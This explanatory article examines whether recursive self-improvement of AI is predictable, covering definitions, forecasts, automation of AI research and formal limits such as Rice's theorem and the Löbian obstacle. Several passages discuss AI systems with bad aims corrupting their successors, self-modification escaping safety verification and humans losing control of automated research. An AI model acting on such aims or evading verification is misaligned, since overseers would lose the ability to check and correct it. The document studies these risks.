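# Is recursive self-improvement of AI inherently unpredictable? How to tell it from bounded iterative improvement

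## What recursive self-improvement is and how it differs from bounded improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and each improvement raises the ability to make the next one. For decades, the idea was discussed mostly by philosophers and futurists. It became a practical matter once AI companies began using their own models to write code, run experiments and help build later models. Some observers expect feedback too fast and erratic for anyone to forecast or manage, while others expect a long run of useful but limited gains, each harder to get than the last. The two groups often use the same terms to mean different things.

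### Good's argument and the step it skips

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The argument relies on repetition, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes explicit. The first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

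Good's premises give a series of ever better machines, but they leave open how much better each one is and how long it takes to build. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better successor, yet the total gain never passes 20 points. The computer scientist J. S. Hall similarly pointed out that if humans can build an intellect equal to their own, it does not follow that either humans or that intellect can improve without limit.

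The name came later, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularizing it, and plausibly coining it, in writings from 2001 and 2008. In his 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky used the term narrowly, for an AI that rewrites its own thinking procedures. If asked for a better way to store and retrieve memories, such an AI could install the answer in itself, then tackle the next problem with a better memory.

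Yudkowsky granted that this might lead to almost no progress. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can process its own code, but this speeds it up only once. Eurisko, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, improved for a few rounds and then stalled. Yudkowsky still thought that such a loop should either stall or grow explosively, because moderate growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. The economist Robin Hanson countered that in most growth processes, dozens of factors speed one another up, and the usual result is steady exponential growth. He argued that runaway growth would need a loop much stronger than everything that dampens it.

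By the time of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky was presenting recursive self-improvement as an open quantitative problem about whether gains in thinking ability, when reinvested, keep producing further gains. The question is still open. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, finds no historical precedent on which to base a forecast, and allows for explosive growth, an early levelling off, or anything in between.

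An example from personal finance in Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates the difference between bounded and recursive improvement. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. If they spend the interest, their income rises to $100,500 and stays there, so past earnings have raised their earning power only once. If they reinvest the interest, and then the interest on that, their earnings compound. One way to tell the two cases apart is to give the person an unexpected $10,000 and see whether their income grows faster from then on.

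Yudkowsky applied the same test to computer chips. The industry looks recursive because Intel's engineers design chips on computers. Yudkowsky guessed that if they had to use ten-year-old machines, the time chips took to double in power would grow from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware that old. Neither side had data, but they were right to argue about how much the pace of research changes when the tools get better or worse.

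### Separating the terms

Cunningham and colleagues found people using "recursive self-improvement" in several incompatible ways. In the loosest sense, it means any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology since the first tools. In the strictest sense, it means AI does all the work of improving itself. Other writers require acceleration. The definition at the start of this section falls between the loosest and strictest senses. It requires a loop that carries gains forward, but how fast the loop runs and how much of the work humans do are left to be measured.

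| Term | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems improve AI systems, and each improvement raises the ability to make the next | Whether progress speeds up; how much of the work people still do |
| Bounded iterative improvement | Repeated improvement against a fixed outside measure, with gains that shrink or stop | Whether the results help to build the next system |
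| Closed loop | The system proposes, checks and applies its own improvements without human review | Whether the improvements are large, or even real |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips | How long the acceleration lasts |
| Intelligence explosion | In formal models, capability growing without limit in finite time; in ordinary use, a very fast and very large rise | At what point reality departs from the model |

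The second row follows a distinction that Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) draw in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. In what they call bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. The evaluator is whatever judges whether a change is an improvement, such as a proof checker, a test suite, another model or a person. In the open-ended kind, the system also changes the standard it is judged by or the process that improves it, so nothing fixed outside the system remains to show whether it is getting better.

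Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tests each new release on a task that is a good example of bounded improvement. In the test, which *When AI builds itself* describes, Claude receives a program for training a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can. The faster version must still pass the tests that show the program works correctly. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Once that room is used up, even a more capable optimizer can add little.

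Bounded tasks can still be part of a recursive process. If a laboratory adopts faster training code, it frees computing time for experiments, and some of those experiments may lead to a model that is better at writing training code. Whether many limited gains add up to recursion therefore depends on what the gains are used for. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) draws a similar line, with recursion beginning when the research process is applied to itself. AI systems already make training and running models more efficient, but this can leave the efficiency of the research process unchanged.

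Whether humans review the changes is a separate question from whether improvement accelerates. Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal scores the changes while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, nobody reviews anything. Nearly all the work they surveyed has a human on the loop. A closed loop need not lead to acceleration, as the compiler example shows. Improvement could still accelerate at a laboratory whose staff approve every change, if each generation of models made the staff sufficiently more productive.

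Self-sustaining acceleration is the hardest of these ideas to establish, because it requires holding outside inputs fixed. If a company doubles its stock of chips and then makes faster progress, the extra chips may be the only reason. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself only while a one percent gain in the efficiency of AI methods raises the rate of further discovery by more than one percent. Even full automation of research would not guarantee that, since ideas could become harder to find or some other input could run short. The condition could also be met for a time and then fail, because the strength of the feedback loop can change. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats growth without limit in finite time as a feature of the equations, and expects something in the real world to interrupt the growth before then.

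### What the "self" is

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" suggests a program editing its own code. Today's large models seldom do this, because their internal numbers stay fixed after training. The nearest thing in regular use is an AI agent (a model that works in a loop with tools and memory) that edits its own harness. Chen and colleagues use "harness" to mean everything around the model that makes it an agent, such as its instructions, tools and stored notes.

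The "self" in recursive self-improvement is usually a whole laboratory. Its staff and models propose changes, its evaluators score them, and its chips run the experiments and train the next model, which then joins the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive improvement this way, and adds that more AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process. A laboratory is likely to improve more slowly than a program rewriting itself, which might finish a round in minutes, because the laboratory has to wait for training runs, chip deliveries and human decisions.

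### How a model is built and where gains come from

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers build it in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Later training makes this predictor useful through examples of good answers and trial and error on scored tasks, such as writing programs that must pass tests. According to *From AGI to ASI*, these later stages have begun to use as much computation as pretraining, and even more. Developers can improve the finished model's performance by letting it reason for longer or giving it tools.

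AI systems improve partly through more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the final model. Performance has often followed approximate power laws, so that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the prediction error by a roughly similar fraction. More data also helps. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade, though models may be able to generate useful data themselves. Better algorithms get more from the same compute and data, and richer training after the prediction stage adds skills that prediction alone does not. To find better methods, laboratories also use experimental compute, the computation needed to test ideas. AI influences methods most directly, since a model can propose and test a new algorithm in an afternoon but cannot produce a chip factory that quickly.

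Algorithmic efficiency measures progress in methods. It is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that halves the compute doubles efficiency. As one simple measure, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year on average. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, and a method that saves a lot of compute at that size may save more or less in a large model.

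"Matching GPT-2" here means reaching the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Before each fragment of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. If it gave the fragment that actually came next a probability of one half, its loss on that fragment is 1 bit; for one quarter the loss is 2 bits, and for one in a thousand about 10. The model's loss is the average over a large sample. It can never reach zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Loss changes smoothly, which makes it good for spotting trends, but a small drop may bring a valuable new skill or nothing anyone would notice.

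Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, come closer to what people care about, but they can't measure further progress once models score near the maximum. Anthropic reports that models went from low single digits to near-perfect scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, in two years. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one make it possible to compare the two, much as shared opponents make it possible to rate chess players who never met on the same scale.

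A gain of five points near the top of such an index need not represent the same amount of research ability as five points lower down, so a straight line on the index does not prove that usefulness is growing steadily. Another common measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Cunningham and colleagues consider both measures flawed.

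### How far AI takes part in its own development

*When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published in June 2026, divides the company's history into five stages. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote the code and documents themselves. Staff then began copying short snippets from chatbots into their editors. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited entire files. By mid-2026, agents were also running code and handing hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, "closing the loop", which has no date, agents would build and train models themselves.

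Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code that the company can attribute to Claude. It is probably an undercount, because attribution has gaps and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code.

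AI's share of the code doesn't measure its share of the progress. Lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic itself thinks that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach, which the company considers the hardest parts of research to hand over. They also review code, and human review became a new bottleneck as the volume grew. Even if AI did four fifths of all the work instantly, the whole would go at most five times faster if people did the remaining fifth at their old speed.

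Clark expects the remaining human share of the work to shrink quickly. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported Clark's estimate of a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. This forecast is about who does the work, not how much better the successor would be or how soon it could produce its own successor. Good's argument left out those two quantities as well.

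## Deciding which claim of unpredictability is being tested

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives the same 60% estimate but warns of a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future" once AI research runs without people. The two claims are compatible because the estimate is about when that will happen, while the warning is about what the world would be like afterward.

People who call recursive self-improvement unpredictable can mean that nobody can tell when and how fast capability will rise, where the rise will stop, which inventions will cause it, or how the successor systems will behave. Someone could forecast one of these well while knowing nothing about another.

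The claims also vary in strength. Calling something unpredictable may mean that nobody could know it in advance, whatever data they had; that nobody knows it yet, though a feasible measurement would help; or that people will learn it only after the time to act has passed. More measurement helps in the second case. In the third, a laboratory can also slow down so that measurements arrive in time to act on them.

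### Speed, ceiling, inventions and behaviour

The claim of unpredictability has a precise version when it concerns speed. In the mathematical models, whether capability becomes infinite in finite time depends on all future feedback, and faster growth later can make up for a slow period now. Toby Ord therefore argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that no finite set of measurements can confirm or exclude such an explosion unless one assumes a particular form of growth. This limit is real but narrow, because a government planning for the next two years does not need to know how the curve behaves at infinity.

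Most uncertainty about speed is more ordinary. Suppose capability starts at 1, and its yearly rate of increase equals its current level raised to some power. After one year, capability reaches 2.69 if the power is 0.98 and 2.75 if it is 1.02. Today's rough measures could easily miss that difference. After ten years, capability is nearly eight times higher with the larger power, and in year 50 it becomes infinite, while with the smaller power it is still finite. More data would eventually distinguish the two cases, but perhaps too late to be useful.

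Outsiders may learn especially late that the pace of progress has changed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz thinks that reading is untenable once the company's unreleased models are included. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sees a deeper problem in that a researcher's rising output is obvious at once, but real scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

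Hardly anyone expects capability to rise forever, but where it will stop is hard to predict because many different limits could apply, including the data available for training, the best that neural networks can do, and the best that silicon chips can do. Growth that will eventually level off also shows little sign of slowing until capability is fairly close to the ceiling. In the simplest S-shaped model, the percentage growth rate has fallen by only a tenth from its initial value when capability reaches a tenth of the ceiling. By the time the rate has halved, capability can double only once more.

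Inventions are the clearest case of something unknowable in advance, because anyone who could fully describe next year's training method would already have it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares the situation to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. The rate of progress can still be predictable when the inventions behind it are not. Chips improved at a fairly regular pace for decades through a series of inventions that nobody could have listed at the outset.

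Learning something too late could do the most damage when it concerns how successor systems behave. People can test a model before relying on it, and they can learn from the harm done by moderately capable models before stronger ones arrive. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would remove the second of these safeguards. A single system with bad aims might also corrupt the systems it helps to build. Both dangers can arise if the next system arrives before anyone has understood the last one, even if the behaviour of both is knowable in principle.

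### Why a limit does not make progress predictable

Whether a process has a ceiling does not determine whether it can be forecast. Capability that doubles every year has no ceiling, but anyone can work out that it will be about a thousand times higher after ten years, and when it will pass a given level. Unbounded growth can also be slow. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, considers a case in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Its level at time T is roughly proportional to T log T, so it never stops rising, but it increases only about twentyfold between year 10 and year 100.

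Explosive growth can be predictable. Ord retells a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve, so each doubling of chip speed halves the wait for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into exactly four years. The date of the runaway can therefore be calculated exactly within the model, though nobody expects real chips to behave this way.

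Now suppose that each year capability either grows by 10% or triples, and that no observation made beforehand shows which will happen. This process is unbounded and unpredictable. After ten years, capability could be as little as 2.6 times its starting level or as much as 59,000 times.

The earlier series of redesigns, which added 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, is bounded and predictable. A forecaster who knew that each gain was half the last could calculate after one round that the gains would total at most 20 points. A one-off breakthrough is also bounded, but it can be much harder to plan for. It might come at an unknown date, multiply capability by anything from two to a thousand, and lead to nothing further. A regulator could be certain that capability would plateau and still not know which protections to prepare.

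Whether improvement counts as bounded can also depend on how it is measured. If a system fails on one task in 10, then one in 20, then one in 40, its success rate rises from 90% to 95% to 97.5% and can never pass 100%. But the average number of tasks between failures doubles each time and has no upper limit. Ord uses a similar example to show that one measure of a system can go to infinity while another reaches its maximum.

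Progress can also be predictable without being manageable. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring as much progress as ten years did before. Even if a forecaster predicted this exactly, institutions would have one year to make adjustments they would otherwise have had ten years to make.

### Who makes which claim

Most of the writers who expect runaway progress do not claim that its speed is unpredictable. Mowshowitz extrapolates from recent data to full recursive self-improvement in perhaps less than a year, and sees "no clear bottlenecks in the way". He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear, but he was surprised by how many people found the latest evidence surprising. He expects the outcome to be very bad, quite possibly fatal to everyone, but this is a prediction about what fast progress would do, not a claim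 that it can't be foreseen.

The *Takeoff Forecast* published with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid takeoff, puts superintelligence at April 2028, with a range from June 2027 to beyond 2100. A disclaimer from December 2025 says the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The scenario's authors, now at AI Futures, have since moved their dates earlier and plan to update them every quarter. That would make little sense if they thought the speed of takeoff was unknowable, so their uncertainty is mostly of the "not known yet" kind.

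The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that it is impossible in principle for people to reliably predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. He has also written that there are "ultimate physical limits to computation", which an essay on the LessWrong forum quotes as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. The two positions are compatible, since a system could stop improving and still be too capable for people to predict its behaviour.

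The sceptics mostly do not predict a standstill. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of almost any other technology, says he could be wrong, and calls for better data. His claim is about whether progress keeps accelerating.

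Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, similarly argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models themselves "dramatically different in nature". This is also a claim about inventions, that better engineering will not supply the ideas for a different kind of system.

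Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, comes closer to predicting a ceiling on improvement. He compares a fully closed loop to a microphone placed near its own speaker, where the sound feeds back until it becomes noise. He expects AI agents without varied input to converge on the same ideas. He also doubts that gains on tasks with checkable answers, such as code and mathematics, will carry over to everything else that research requires.

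Ord uses the same microphone to illustrate growth in steps, with the sound getting louder each time it passes through the loop. Both descriptions are accurate, because the volume climbs quickly and then levels off when the amplifier reaches its limit. The comparison cannot show how far AI would improve before levelling off. It also applies best to a sealed system, whereas laboratories keep adding data, chips and human direction. Salvaggio's point about checkable tasks is stronger because experiments can test it.

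Narayanan and Kapoor place most of the unpredictability outside AI systems. In their 2025 guide, they argue that technical progress is easier to predict than its effects on society. One of their examples is a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. They found the essay eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social impact. They also argued that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems.

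At that time, they thought the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, but their emphasis has since shifted. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends their framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research. They see a growing gap between open-ended research tasks and checkable ones.

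Narayanan still expects no sudden break even if AI can do every task that people know how to specify. Humans would still have to do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize, and this would limit the overall pace. He cites software engineering as a precedent, since AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster. Narayanan admits that the precedent is no guarantee, and a laboratory that automated the work between tasks would remove the bottleneck he relies on. He worries about that case because people could then lose control of the process.

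So the dispute is less about predictability than it first appears. Mowshowitz and Naam make conflicting forecasts about speed, and they disagree about how strongly better AI speeds up the next improvement. Salvaggio, like Kapoor and colleagues, also asks whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to the rest of research. Researchers can investigate both questions without first deciding whether anyone can predict the behaviour of a superintelligence.

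### What each view predicts

If a laboratory took AI tools away from its researchers, progress would probably slow on any of these views, so that result alone would not distinguish between them. Naam, for instance, thinks better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace. The test would become informative if the laboratory then returned the tools and tracked whether progress went back to a steady rate or started speeding up again.

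If forecasters keep guessing too low, they can raise their guesses, so repeated errors in the same direction suggest a poor model of a process that a better model might predict. The case for real unpredictability would be stronger if errors stayed large in both directions even as the data and models improved.

The table adds a third view, that the speed is unpredictable, although none of the writers above holds it in this strong form. The predictions follow from the views and are not quotations from their supporters.

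| What to measure | If acceleration sustains itself | If gains are gradual or limited | If speed is truly unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth at fixed compute and staffing | Keeps getting faster | Steady at best, and eventually slower | Speeds up and slows down with no stable pattern |
| Gains per round of improvement | Grow, or arrive sooner each time | Shrink, or take longer to arrive | Vary widely, with past gains a poor guide to the next |
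| Removing AI help, then restoring it | Progress slows, then starts accelerating again | Progress slows, then returns to a steady or declining pace | The effect differs greatly from one trial to the next |
| Forecast error | Constant-growth forecasts fall further and further short; models with a strong loop do better | Constant-growth forecasts do well at first, then come out too high if progress levels off | Errors stay large in both directions, even with better data |

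## Checking the arguments that self-improvement cannot be predicted

Several writers have argued that self-improvement cannot be predicted, a few of them with formal proofs. If they were right, measuring the feedback loop would be wasted effort. Their arguments draw on chess, the theory of computation, logic and chaos, but most concern how an advanced system will behave and have little bearing on how fast capability will rise.

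### Predicting a smarter agent

The mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge once tried to write something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do. Vinge extended this point to forecasting in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that once machines smarter than people drive progress, existing models of the world stop working, and even careful extrapolation runs into "an opaque wall across the future".

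Chess makes the argument more exact. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, applies this reasoning to any agent smarter than the person trying to predict it. The entry makes an exception for very simple, closed settings. In noughts and crosses, for example, people already know the best play, so no opponent can beat them with a move they failed to foresee.

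The argument is sound, but it applies only to the individual moves. Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would steer towards winning positions. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky compares this to a friend driving someone to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't guess a single turn but confidently expects to arrive, because the friend wants to get there and knows the way.

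A reader objected in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, that coins behave the same way. Nobody can predict one toss, but about half of many tosses will be heads. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the difference with an imaginary chess player, RandomBlue. At each turn, a spectator gives a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. The spectator therefore has the same forecast for each player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win far more often. They would suspect that a strange move by Deep Blue had a strength they overlooked, but that one by RandomBlue was a blunder. This is because they know something about Deep Blue's aim that their probabilities for individual moves leave out.

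Under the standard Elo system for chess ratings, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points. Calculating this doesn't require predicting either player's moves.

The chess case is reassuring only if people know what the system is aiming at. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its criterion for a good position, but a large language model's aims emerge from training, and developers have to infer them from its behaviour. A chess program also has very few ways to act. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board but knows that it won't knock the board over. People can rule out far less for an AI agent that can write and run code on the internet.

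In recursive self-improvement, a chess move corresponds to an invention, and winning corresponds to producing a more capable successor. People may be able to predict that a strong research system will find improvements without being able to name any of them. The argument therefore supports the claim that inventions and exact behaviour are unpredictable, but it doesn't show that the speed of improvement is. The chess case doesn't show that the speed is predictable either, since you can know who will win without knowing how many moves the game will take.

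Vinge reserved "unknowable" for the world after greater-than-human intelligence arrives, and treated the timing of that arrival as something to forecast and test. In his 1993 essay, he predicted that it would arrive between 2005 and 2030, and that what followed would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution. He also wrote that if he was wrong, people would see hardware performance level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

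### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy bases his claim that people cannot predict a smarter system's specific actions on a short proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

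The argument's weak step is the inference that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether someone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through all its calculations on paper. In principle they could, without becoming any better at chess. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who checked one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. With a second computer and a copy of the program, the same prediction takes no longer than the original calculation.

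Developers rely on this when they test a model before release. They can't reproduce every situation the model will meet. This is a serious problem, but it comes from the variety of the world and would also arise with a system less intelligent than its developers.

Yampolskiy's conclusion is also narrower than his paper's title, because it rules out only precise and consistent prediction. He accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. His review of other writers includes the physicist Michael Nielsen's reply to Vinge that the laws of physics let people rule out some futures even after machines become dominant. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can make AI 100% safe but that people can make it safer. His argument supports a limit on predicting behaviour in detail, but it does not cover the rate of progress.

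### What Rice's theorem rules out

Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, which the mathematician H. G. Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, meaning the output, if any, that they give for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, which a procedure can count.

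The proof builds on Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that used it to check whether the program itself would stop, and then did the opposite of the answer.

Now imagine a perfect safety checker. To find out whether some program P stops, build a new program that runs P without showing anything and then, once P has finished, deletes all the user's files. If P runs forever, the new program never deletes anything, so it is safe. If P stops, the new program is unsafe. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether P stops, for any P at all. Since no procedure can do that, no perfect safety checker can exist. (If the property counts a program that does nothing as unsafe, the same construction works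 with a safe action at the end.)

The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, anyone can prove that a program which doubles a number and then stops will never delete a file. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that developers should build systems they can verify instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. Developers would start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. This method can produce an unlimited number of systems with guarantees, although it does not cover most possible programs.

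A simple neural network performs a fixed number of operations and always stops, so someone could in principle check its output for every input. But a prompt of 100 ordinary characters takes up about 800 bits, which allows more than 10^240 different inputs, too many to check. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that takes less computation, a filter that checks each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. The filter guarantees that no bad output gets through, whatever the network does inside, provided that someone can define a bad output. Nobody can yet do that for human values. The guarantee can also fail when developers run the network in a loop as an agent, because the loop may never stop and a filter that checks single outputs may miss the harm that a long series of them does.

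In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that self-modification raises a further difficulty. One finite system may be verifiable at one moment, but a guarantee about a self-modifying system has to cover whatever it turns into next. Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to the change instead of the program, and proves that no procedure can determine in every case whether a safe system will still be safe after its next modification. He argues that using a second AI to check the first would not help, because an AI able to audit a general system would be just as hard to verify.

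These results still concern a procedure that must work for every system and every kind of change, but a designer can restrict the changes. For example, a system might be allowed to rewrite itself only when it supplies a proof that the new version keeps the property, and a small, fixed program could check that proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker need not be a general AI, which weakens the argument about auditors. However, the checker will reject many safe changes that nobody has proved safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such arrangements and accepts that they can work, but says they require giving up freedom to self-modify, quick checking or an exact guarantee. His stronger claim, that only narrow AI can have a lasting guarantee, depends partly on defining general AI as a system with no limits on how it changes.

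Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use Rice's theorem differently, to prove that no procedure can decide, for every rewritten program, whether its performance reaches a given level. Their design avoids this problem by running each candidate for a limited number of steps and scoring what it does. Laboratories do much the same with benchmarks. Such a test can be wrong, because a program that does well for a thousand steps may fail on the next, but people can measure how often this happens.

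Rice's theorem supports the claim that no method can verify the behaviour of every possible successor. It also applies to a word processor's next update, and to improvement that levels off after three rounds. Because it applies to bounded and recursive improvement alike, it can't explain why one would be predictable and the other not.

### Self-improvement by proof, and the problem of self-trust

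The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, as a self-improving system that would make only changes it had proved to be beneficial. Its initial program has one part that does the machine's ordinary work and another that searches for proofs. The machine also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial state, what is known about its environment, and how to calculate its expected future reward.

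The search goes as follows:

1. The proof searcher works through possible proofs, looking for one that compares two options. The machine can switch to a specific new program now, or keep the old one and go on searching.
2. When it finds a proof that switching gives the higher expected reward, a checking routine verifies each step.
3. The machine then hands control to the new program, which may rewrite almost everything, including the proof searcher. Only a few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the incoming data, are off limits.
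4. If the new program still contains a proof searcher, the search starts again from there.

The option of continuing to search includes every better program that the machine might find later, so a proved switch is better than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber showed such changes to be globally optimal in this sense. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and its guarantee is only as reliable as their description of the world. It also doesn't establish how soon a useful proof will be found, if ever, or how big the improvement will be, so the machine's rate of progress could be completely unknown even if it provably never makes a bad change.

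A machine that relies on proofs also has trouble approving a successor that relies on them too. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose a system acts only when it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe, and it wants to build a smarter successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It can't list the successor's actions beforehand, by the chess argument. As Arbital explains, it therefore has to reason about all of them at once, in statements of the form "for every action the successor takes".

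A consistent system can't approve its successor by reasoning that the successor will act only if it has proved the action safe, that whatever it proves is true, and that the action will therefore be safe. The second step requires the system to accept that every statement provable from its own axioms is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a system of this kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can already prove S. A system that accepted the principle for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1, and so would be inconsistent.

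A parent system can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms, which the parent's stronger axioms can prove reliable. But the axioms then get weaker with each generation, and a simple version of the scheme works for only a fixed number of generations. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), removed this limit by finding an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. However, proving that a successor's theory is free of contradictions gives less assurance than proving that everything the successor will prove is true.

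Fallenstein and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, studied another problem, the procrastination paradox, which arises when a machine trusts its successors too much. A machine that must press a button at some point reasons that its successor will press it, so it can safely wait. Each successor reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, made reasoning about smarter successors part of a wider research programme on reliable agents.

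Other remedies use probability instead of proof. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be almost exactly right about them, although requiring it to be exactly right would lead to a contradiction. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an idealised reasoner that learns, in the long run, to trust its own future judgments. It is far too slow to use in practice, but it shows that a reasonable degree of self-trust is logically possible.

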